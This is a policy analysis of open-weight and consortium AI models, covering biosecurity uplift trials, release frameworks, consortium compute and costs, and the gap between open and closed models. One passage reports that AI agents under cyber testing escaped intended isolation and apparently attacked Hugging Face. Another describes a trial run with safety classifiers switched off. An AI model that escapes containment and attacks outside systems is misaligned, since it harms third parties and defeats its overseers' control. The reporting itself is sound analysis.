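The trial's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble part of the process of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

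Few people in either group completed the three central tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded in growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. But the AI group got further on average, and led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

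The trial found no significant effect of AI, but it was too small to rule out an important one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the central tasks, about three times the share that did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

The results are relevant to open models, even though the participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were switched off, so the participants had roughly the access someone has after removing the safeguards from an open model. Since leading open models were less than a year behind closed ones, those available in mid-2026 probably had similar general abilities to the models in the trial.

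The trial cannot show what people could do with a joint model released in 2027, because newer systems make fewer mistakes in planning experiments and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than real life in one respect, because participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find their own materials.

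Results from computer-based work are more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of tasks in which beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet. AI may therefore help much more with planning and analysis than with work done by hand, though automated laboratories could make that difference matter less.

Reflection AI, a member of the Nemotron Coalition, tried to measure marginal risk directly. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for producing a dangerous virus with help from either Kimi K3 or an early version of Reflection's own model, Beam. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model helped novices meaningfully, but said that the results were not statistically significant and that one unusual participant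 strongly affected them. The trial was too small to rule out a difference between the models. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### What defenders gain

Supporters of open weights reply that open models also help the people who protect outsiders. Companies can run these models on their own machines to look for security flaws or investigate a break-in, without a provider's filter mistaking their work for an attack.

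The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face became the main example. OpenAI, a laboratory known for its closed models, later found that the attack had probably come from its own AI agents, whose cyber skills it was testing. The research organisation METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face reportedly relied on an open-weight model in its response.

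The example is evidence that defenders benefit from having a model they control, but it is weaker evidence that publishing frontier weights makes people safer overall. OpenAI could act to contain its agents once it identified them as the likely attackers, but it could not have stopped the same agents if criminals had run them on downloaded weights.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and others announced two weeks after the intrusion, extends this argument to shared security tools. Its members can improve on each other's work, and organisations too small to have their own security researchers can use the results. As a chip maker, NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument.

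Anthropic's Dario Amodei made clear in his July statement that he is not convinced wide access favours defenders, and there are good reasons for doubt. An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, whereas a defender has to find it, repair it and persuade everyone who uses the software to install the repair. Bengio and colleagues note that both sides can use the same tools to find flaws, and cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Attackers still have to choose a target, get in and avoid detection, and a capable model does not remove all of these obstacles.

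The compulsory safety tests that Amodei wants would still allow a consortium to publish a model that passed. But defenders would have no open copy of a model that failed, which is the situation supporters of the alliance want to avoid.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) approaches the disagreement by considering how withholding a model affects attackers and defenders separately. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that with the model attackers would cause an extra $30 million of damage a month, while defenders would prevent $20 million. The value of withholding it is

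($30 million × months attackers wait) − ($20 million × months defenders wait)

If attackers and defenders both wait four months for a substitute, withholding the model saves $40 million. But if attackers find one after a month and defenders still wait four, withholding it costs society $50 million. Tests like AISI's measure the gap between release dates, but not how quickly either group finds a substitute or how much of a model's ability turns into actual attacks or repairs.

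### What a developer should do before publishing

In the *Framework*, published in November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that openness brings substantial benefits but that developers have to manage most of the risk before release. They recommend several steps:

1. Before training, filter dangerous material from the data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. This difference tends to grow with the size of the model.
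2. After training, try to remove the safeguards and measure what the model can then do. Give auditors full access to the weights so that they can do the same.
3. Compare the results with what people can already get from open and closed models.
4. Repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the data, the training methods or the tools that the model can use.
5. Choose how to release the model, and publish enough documentation for outsiders to check the work.

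The amount of testing should depend on how the model compares with the closed frontier. Concordia AI and Z.AI ask for the most intensive tests and an outside audit if a model exceeds that frontier, standard tests if it matches it, and lighter tests if it is well below it.

They also want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The judgement depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tampering, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable after hospitals and software companies have improved their defences, but too dangerous a year earlier. The result places the model in one of three zones:

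| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone alters the model | Publish the weights, with basic safety measures and documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with additional protection | Restrict access or release the model in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The hardest decisions concern the yellow zone, where risk is moderate. A closed provider can respond to such a risk by checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious requests, but neither measure works once a model's weights are published. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore expect estimates of the remaining risk to be less certain for open models.

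Developers follow the *Framework* voluntarily, and it has no formula for combining the four considerations, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because Concordia AI and Z.AI found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish, after very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish.

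### Staged release and vetted access

There are two main alternatives to publishing the weights immediately. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and eventually publishes the weights if it finds no serious problem. With vetted access, only people the developer approves can use the model, and the weights may never become public.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. The *Framework* reports that the company first let selected security partners test the model in controlled conditions, then opened access more widely, including through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a commercial developer can release a model in stages, but not how thorough the tests were, since Z.AI co-wrote the *Framework* and the account comes from its own announcement.

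Anthropic's Project Glasswing is closer to vetted access, because only its members can use Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. The two approaches have different costs:

| | Staged release | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Testers first, then customers, and eventually everyone | Only approved people and organisations |
| What the developer can do about misuse | Stop or change its plans until it publishes the weights | Withdraw access at any time, if the weights stay on its servers |
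| What outsiders gain | Time to prepare, and perhaps the discovery of a serious problem | Protection that lasts as long as nobody steals or leaks the weights |
| What users lose | A few weeks or months | Independence from the developer |

A staged release reduces the final risk only if the developer is willing to change its plans or defenders use the time well. If early testers report a serious problem and the developer publishes anyway, outsiders have gained only a delay. The test period also has to be realistic, because a few friendly companies may never try the kinds of misuse that appear when millions of people can download the model.

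Vetted access protects outsiders better but gives up much of what smaller countries want from a joint model. An approved university would still depend on someone else's decision, and a government could interrupt access as the United States did with Fable 5. Letting approved users download the weights would make them more independent, but the developer could not take those copies back, and each additional user would increase the chance of a leak.

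Casper and colleagues examined technical compromises, and none is ready for a frontier model. A developer can keep part of the model on its own server, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer can also tie a model to approved hardware, but few organisations would have it. Methods that keep the model encrypted while it runs can handle only tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the 70 billion in the largest Apertus model.

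### What changes when a group builds the model

A consortium has more people to check a model than a single company does. Suppose, with invented figures, that five members each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious danger and that any one of them can stop the release. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

A single company with the same skill would miss it half the time. But the members are unlikely to be fully independent, since they work on the same model and may use the same tests. If all five rely on one report from the team that trained the model, they are hardly safer than one company.

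Membership also creates more places from which the weights can escape. If ten members each hold a copy before publication, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it or losing it to a thief, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The consortium can reduce this risk by keeping the weights in one place and letting members use the model through an API. Members can still test its behavior through the API, but anyone who needs to test for tampering would have to work where the weights are.

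Ideally, the members would share a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Each would then have reason to check the others' work, and a company with a valuable reputation might insist that the group adopt higher standards. In practice, a member that supplied only data or test questions may assume that safety is someone else's job.

Joint projects also make it harder for victims to establish who was responsible. Casper and colleagues warn that this is already difficult when many organisations modify and redistribute a model. Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become its legal provider. But Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held responsible for harm after someone deliberately alters an open-weight model.

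Members can reduce their antitrust risk by giving the work to a separate organisation, but if that organisation has little money, it may be unable to compensate anyone harmed by misuse. To prevent this, members could insure the organisation or agree in advance to share its liabilities.

The pressure to publish may also be stronger in a consortium. A company that finds a danger in its own model can keep the weights private and still sell access. Members of an open-model project joined because they expected published weights, and some may have planned products around them. A chip maker loses sales if the model reaches fewer users. A government that promised its universities an open model would have to explain why they cannot have it. If the members have already spent $2 billion, those who want to delay will have to persuade partners who can see what they would lose by waiting much more clearly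 than the harm a delay might prevent.

Lambert proposed early access as a benefit for paying members, but it could also be the first stage of a careful release, since a member that receives the model six months before everyone else has time to test it. However, paying members may not be good at finding the model's dangers, and a member building its own product may prefer to keep quiet about a problem that would delay publication. The consortium would also need testers who have no stake in the release date, such as AISI or independent biologists.

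The members can make such a delay easier to accept by settling the terms before training begins. They could agree which test results would stop publication, who would run the tests and what members would receive if the weights stayed private. API access would give paying members some return on their money, but the countries and universities that had counted on a free copy would still not get one.

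## Can a consortium build a model close to the frontier?

Most of the benefits supporters hope for and the harms critics fear depend on how close to the frontier a consortium can get. A free copy or six months of early access is useful only if the model is good. If a joint model trails far behind other free models, universities and small firms have little reason to use it, so closed laboratories lose few customers to it and chip makers sell little extra hardware. Attackers would also prefer the better models, so the joint model would add little risk of misuse.

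### What public consortia have built

No company consortium has built a frontier model, so the evidence comes mainly from groups that trained models on public supercomputers. Three of them show how such projects have developed since 2022:

| | BLOOM | Apertus | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | 20 European universities, companies and computing centres |
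| First release | 2022 | 2025 | Small test models from 2025, a larger one since |
| Public computing power | Jean Zay, in France | Alps, in Switzerland | Four European supercomputers |
| Largest model | 176 billion parameters | 70 billion | 9 billion |
| Published | Weights, with details of the data and training | Weights, code, data scripts and intermediate versions | Weights, data, code and intermediate versions |

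BigScience built BLOOM to try to reproduce the kind of model that OpenAI kept closed. BLOOM had almost exactly as many parameters as GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI had introduced two years earlier, but by then Google had already announced PaLM, with 540 billion. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to ability, but BigScience showed that a public group could train a model as large as a leading closed one from two years before. Newer open models have long since overtaken BLOOM, and its influence is now mostly on later projects. *Position*, by Tan and colleagues, credits BigScience and two other community groups, LAION and EleutherAI, with setting off a wave of open data sets and models.

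EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the team trained the models on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 chips. About 40% of the text was not in English. The team used only openly available text and left out pages from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, even when older collections already contained those pages.

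The Apertus team reports that its model is the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests and sometimes beats open-weight models of the same size whose developers disclose much less. But the team's own results put the 70-billion-parameter model well behind similarly sized open-weight models, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told the broadcaster that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. That is one practitioner's estimate, but it is a far larger gap than the four to seven months that AISI measured between the best open and closed models on cyberattacks.

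Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. The team continued training the existing models instead of starting again, adding 2 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. Apertus can now take images and sound as input and work through a problem in steps before answering. Swiss AI's model documentation, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, claimed performance comparable to other models of similar size, but at release it left the scores for a later technical report.

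Liip, a Zurich digital agency, compared both versions of Apertus with commercial models in ZüriCityGPT, its tool for answering questions about the city. The first version won 3 questions against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, lost 9 and tied 8. Version 1.5 won 2 against the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 6 and tied 12. The increase in ties suggests that Apertus has improved, but 20 questions about one city are a small test, and easy questions often produce ties. Liip told Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus in work for clients.

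Other organisations have adopted Apertus. The canton of Ticino is moving the translation of its administrative documents to the model, which lets its migration office process personal files in several languages without sending them to a commercial provider. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to CSCS (2026). AI Singapore built a version of its SEA-LION model on Apertus because it needed to know exactly what data had gone into it.

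Apertus had more than 4 million downloads in its first year and at least 70 deployments outside the project, according to Swissinfo. It averaged about 330,000 downloads a month, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million in January 2026. Apertus has found users who care about openness, languages and confidentiality, but it has not become a general alternative to the leading open models.

OpenEuroLLM has more partners than Apertus and has so far produced a much smaller model. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project with Finland's AMD Silo AI. The project began in early 2025 and spent its first year mostly on groundwork. According to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the partners wrote software for training on several supercomputers, assembled a shared catalogue of data and trained many small models to compare languages and data sets.

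The consortium's newest release, Prelude 9B, has 9 billion parameters. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* reports that the partners trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The project's budget is about 860 million Czech crowns, or roughly €35 million. Prelude is a base model, and the consortium warned against using it as a chatbot before further training and promised a post-trained version within weeks.

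Tan and colleagues describe OpenEuroLLM's models as still unremarkable in quality next to families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They wrote this before Prelude appeared, when the project had released only small reference models. Jan Hajič, who coordinates the project, said in March 2026 that building an open model within a large consortium was challenging and that finding enough computing power for the final models remained a problem.

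### The Oxford plan to pool resources

The Swiss project is nearing the limit of one small country's computers. Its team is training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of chips for release in 2027, and co-lead Imanol Schlag said it would be the largest model the project could train on its own infrastructure, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Swissinfo reports some debate over whether it should.

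The most detailed proposal for multinational development is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *A Blueprint* argues that a partnership of middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", could build competitive frontier models by combining three resources.

The first is computing power. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, and the French machine Alice Recoque was due in 2026. The plan also counts on five European AI gigafactories with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that countries would share the one-time cost of training and each pay for its own inference.

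A consortium also needs talent. Among the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries, enough computing power and a public purpose could bring many of them home. But the 87 include people who left for American companies and may not want to return. Citation counts also miss many of the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together for months.

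The third is data. Most training text is already public, and the expensive part is paying experts to write, check and label examples. Partners could split that cost and add data that their governments and companies own. They would still lack the feedback that closed laboratories get from millions of users. Apertus has started to collect some. Since September 2026, people who use it in Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have been able to share their conversations anonymously with the researchers.

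Abecassis and colleagues are more cautious about money. They expect existing and planned computers to be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but add that "significantly more investments are probably required" to keep up as the frontier moves. Their projections show why:

| Year | Cost of a leading training run | Cost of a leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
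| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The cost of a run grows by a factor of 2.4 each year in these projections. Suppose a consortium raises enough for a leading run in 2026 and then keeps its budget the same. The share of a leading run that it can afford falls to

2027: 1 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 42%

2028: 1 ÷ 2.4² ≈ 17%

Governments usually commit money at a fixed level for several years, but to keep up, a partnership would need a budget that more than doubles every year or much more efficient methods. The projections are also uncertain. They extend past trends, leave out staff costs and cover a single training run, while a laboratory needs many experiments and some failed runs to produce one good model. Other forecasts are higher. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

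Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership does not have to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost through better designs and a narrow focus. Both are single companies with concentrated teams, though, so their success does not show that a group of governments could do the same. The plan lets the founding members decide whether to release the weights openly and assumes, for illustration, that they would license the models.

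### Public machines beside a private cluster

The $3 billion in the projections for 2025 is the price of the hardware on which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its model Grok-3. It covers chips, servers and networking. If each chip costs about $30,000 with its share of the other equipment, the number of chips is

$3 billion ÷ $30,000 = 100,000

This is a rough estimate, but it is good enough for a comparison:

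| Computing power | Chips | Compared with the xAI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Used to train Prelude 9B | 1,024 | 1% |
| Used to train Apertus, at most | 4,096 | 4% |
| The whole Jupiter supercomputer | 24,000 | 24% |
| All known clusters in the G7 countries except the United States | 79,000 | 79% |
| One planned European gigafactory | 100,000 or more | 100% or more |

The figure for the G7 countries converts different chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It comes from a database of known clusters, which probably misses some. The other rows count chips of different generations. Those used for Prelude are much older and slower than xAI's, while the gigafactories should have faster ones. Even so, one company's cluster in 2025 had more computing power than the recorded total for Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

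OpenEuroLLM's allocation looks similar in GPU hours. Tan and colleagues put it at more than 10 million across the four supercomputers. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use 10 million GPU hours in about four days. The 100 million hours a year that governments are considering for the European Future AI Initiative would last the same cluster about six weeks.

A finished gigafactory would narrow the gap considerably, since it would have as many chips as a leading company used in 2025. But the leading cluster in 2027 is projected to cost 3.6 times as much as the one in 2025. A public supercomputing centre also has to divide its time among climate scientists, chemists and other AI projects, while a company can give its whole cluster to one model for months.

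Machines spread across several countries can do less together than the same number in one place. During training, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Partners can reduce this traffic by letting each site train for longer before it exchanges results, an approach that Project Tapestry is testing. Abecassis and colleagues suggest distributed methods for part of the work, but accept that concentrated computing power will keep some advantage and propose a few core facilities.

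### Whether members can agree on one model

With more chips, a consortium's members would still have to agree on what to train. Lambert's objection to company consortia is that training goes best when one team follows its own needs, and this applies equally to public consortia. Several of the choices members must agree on are hard to reverse once base training begins.

The mixture of training text causes the most direct conflict. A fixed amount of computing power is enough to train on a fixed number of tokens, so text in one language displaces text in another, or computer code. About 6 of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus were in languages other than English. This helps users who speak those languages but leaves less room for code, and Apertus is weak at programming. OpenEuroLLM tried to settle the matter by training a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each,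 varying the mixture of languages. Such tests can show how much a model's Czech improves when more of the text is Czech, and how much its other languages suffer, but the partners still have to decide whose language matters more.

The partners must also agree on a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One designed mainly for English breaks words in other languages into more pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use in those languages. OpenEuroLLM built its own tokenizer from European languages. Replacing a tokenizer later usually requires a lot of retraining.

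Members can settle disagreements about size more cheaply. With the same design and the same training text, the computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. An 8-billion model therefore adds only about

8 ÷ 70 ≈ 11%

to the cost of training a 70-billion one. The Apertus team trained both, and has since released 16 compact models for people with limited hardware. Members that want different sizes can therefore share a project, as long as they agree on the text.

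Partners' competing commitments are harder to fix. OpenEuroLLM's partners include Aleph Alpha and LightOn, companies with their own AI products, and research centres that have worked on national models. The consortium also plans new versions of Poro, a model family that began as a Finnish project. Each partner can reasonably keep working on the models its own users need, but that work takes staff and computing time from the joint model. Governments also support their own models. CNA's *Portugal launches first open-source AI model, joining Europe's sovereignty push* reports that in July 2026 Portugal launched Amalia, a national model that Portuguese universities and research institutes built with €5.5 million of EU recovery funds.

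### Three ways around divided aims

One reply is to give the work to a separate laboratory with its own managers. Abecassis and colleagues want member governments to oversee the partnership while appointed leaders make the daily decisions. They draw on projects such as CERN and the fusion reactor ITER, but acknowledge that these models would need major changes to keep pace with AI. The "Airbus for AI" company and the European Future AI Initiative would also have their own staff.

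A lead partner can play a similar role. In the Nemotron Coalition, only NVIDIA and Mistral train the base model. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages. The competition's target was more than 400 billion parameters (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). That would be over 40 times the size of Prelude, and EUROPA has yet to show that it can build a model that large.

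Independent managers can stop members from arguing over every decision, but the members still control the next budget. Members also get less for their money if the laboratory ignores them, since a say in the design is one of the few benefits that outsiders do not get. Public funders may accept this more easily than companies, because they also value benefits to citizens who pay nothing.

A consortium can also aim for something narrower than the frontier. Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and is meant to be a transparent foundation that others can build on. The migration office in Ticino benefits from this even though the model is weak at programming, because for confidential translation, a model that runs under the canton's control may be better than a more capable one that does not. But a consortium that does this gives up on a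 joint model that could compete with closed laboratories for most of their customers.

Abecassis and colleagues suggest a more ambitious version, in which the partnership specialises in reliable AI for hospitals, governments and other cautious buyers. But a reputation for openness does not guarantee reliability. Liip found that Apertus 1.5 still trailed commercial models on faithfulness, its most important measure, which is whether the sources support every part of an answer. Some of the errors came from the software that finds documents for the model, so a consortium selling reliability would also have to build good software around the model.

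The cheapest option is to start from an existing open model. The Commission's translation department did this in July 2026, building a model for EU institutions on Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. It used Euramis, a database of professionally translated EU texts, to improve the model's use of official terminology. Slator, which covers the translation industry, reports that the new model beat Mixtral in every language tested on a benchmark based on institutional texts.

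This shows that public bodies can improve an open model with data that only they have. But the result is weak evidence of how the new model compares with the best models of 2026, because the original model dates from 2023 and the test covered the kind of text on which the Commission had trained the new one. The Commission chose Mixtral partly because it is European. Starting from a stronger foreign model would bring a consortium closer to the frontier, but would keep the dependence on a foreign developer that a joint model is meant to reduce.

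### Too little money or the wrong organisation

Public consortia have so far built models well behind the frontier. Lack of money and poor organisation could both explain this, and the projects have spent so little that it is hard to separate the two. At the Airbus brief's rate of $1.50 an hour, OpenEuroLLM's 10 million GPU hours are worth about $15 million. Grok-4's training run, a leading one in 2025, cost an estimated $0.5 billion, more than 30 times as much. Even a perfectly managed team would struggle to reach the frontier on OpenEuroLLM's budget.

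Apertus 70B does badly even against companies' open-weight models of the same size, though matching size removes only part of the difference in scale. The gap could come from poor organisation, companies' heavy spending on post-training, or the rules that the Swiss team set for its data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who chose Apertus for its openness, told Swissinfo that fully open developers probably cannot use some data, which affects how capable their models are.

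Comparisons among fully open models are fairer, because their developers accept similar limits. Apertus was among the best of them on multilingual tests at its release, so a public consortium did not obviously do worse than other open projects. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) covers EuroLLM, another fully open European family. It reports that the family's 9-billion-parameter model consistently beats Apertus 8B, and that the larger EuroLLM is the strongest fully open European model in the comparison. EuroLLM's developers tested their own models, and they acknowledge that the family still trails the best open-weight models overall.

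A consortium with billions of dollars could still fail to reach the frontier if it lacked enough leading researchers. Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta appeared to struggle partly for this reason, despite having abundant computing power and data. Salaries in public institutions would make hiring these researchers harder.

No public consortium has yet spent as much on a model as a leading laboratory does, so it is not known what one would achieve with that much money. EUROPA may provide better evidence because it has a lead company and a target size much closer to that of the largest models. If it matches company models of similar size, lack of scale will look like the main reason for the earlier results. If it falls well short, its partners will have to examine their data, staffing and decision-making before asking governments for a larger computer.

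## What a joint model adds when other open models exist

Anyone choosing a joint model will compare it with the open-weight models they can already download for free, and most of the best of those come from Chinese companies. The benefit of a joint model is only what it offers beyond these existing models.

### The open models already available

The strongest open model of summer 2026 was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. At launch it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, third behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Moonshot sold access first and scheduled the release of the weights for later.

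Several other companies also publish capable models:

| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro and V4-Flash, April 2026, then V4.1-Flash |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.3 in August 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | The Qwen family; it previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July 2026 |
| Xiaomi and Tencent | China | The MiMo and Hy families |
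| Meta | United States | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 |
| Google and OpenAI | United States | Gemma 4, April 2026, and gpt-oss, August 2025 |

Developers use these models heavily. OpenRouter passes requests from software developers to many AI providers. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of the eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month as the developer whose models received the most requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks.

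The newest open models can do work that earlier ones could not. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that unsettled investors in January 2025. It judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

### How far open models trail closed ones

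Mozilla and Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, both estimate that open models are about four months behind closed ones, but they used different methods.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was on average four months behind the leading closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap was the time since that date. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random samples of its data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these samples.

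This rule is generous, and the gap grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. The choice of rule also matters for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, which was five months behind on scores alone. When it appeared on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 13 November 2025 (149.7) but less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November (153.5).

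Mozilla's September report compared the best open and closed models on 1 September. The open model was 3 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 5 points behind on Epoch's, where the gap had averaged 8 points from January to May. The gap on any one day depends heavily on who has just released a model, and closed laboratories have released newer models since.

Mozilla also estimated the gap from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It found that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so at any moment they could handle tasks

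2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's work.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla calculates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If that continued, the gap would eventually disappear. However, Epoch's average gap rose from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four months in 2026.

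The true gap may also be larger than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may make open models look worse than they are, according to the same analysis, because testers often reach them through outside hosts, some of which may serve them badly. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes later estimates of six to seven months for cyberattack skills and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

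How Kimi K3 compares with other leading models depends on the task. It ranked first for website code in blind votes by developers, and it nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3 against 88.8. But it was 92 points behind Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that uses the Elo rating system from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla took most of these results from the models' own developers.

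These gaps limit how much ability a joint model can add. If it only equals the best free model, it adds none. If it equals the best closed model, its users get that level of ability sooner than they would have, so

gain = extra value per month × months until another open model catches up

Suppose a software company would earn an extra $50,000 a month from a model as good as the best closed one, after paying to run it. A joint model that good would be worth $200,000 to the company if another open model matched it after four months, and $350,000 if that took seven. To keep providing this benefit, the consortium would have to match the closed laboratories again with its next model.

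### What free models have done to prices

Competition among hosts keeps open models cheap. The most thorough study of this effect is *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle of MIT and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech. They collected daily prices and usage for models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with test scores from two independent rankings.

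Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, or 87% less. Sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. The open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on a test of graduate-level science.

Even so, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. This is a correlation, and they do not claim that openness itself caused the lower use.

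They then estimated what customers could have saved. For each closed model in use, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a given test, and assumed that all the customers switched. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and scored higher on both science and programming. Switching would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, with a middle estimate of 70.6%. Applied to a market they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, this gives

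$35.1 billion × 70.6% ≈ $24.8 billion a year

The figure is a rough upper estimate of the savings people were missing. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and its users may not be typical. Tests also leave out qualities that businesses pay for, such as reliability, legal accountability and compatibility with their existing software. Customers could also have saved part of that amount by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. Actual savings from open models were much smaller, at $350 million to $1.23 billion a year.

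Open models now handle far more of OpenRouter's traffic than they did in 2025, so customers have probably made some of the missing savings already. But they still seem to keep closed models for the most valuable work. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that closed models handled high-value tasks and open models handled large volumes of cheaper ones.

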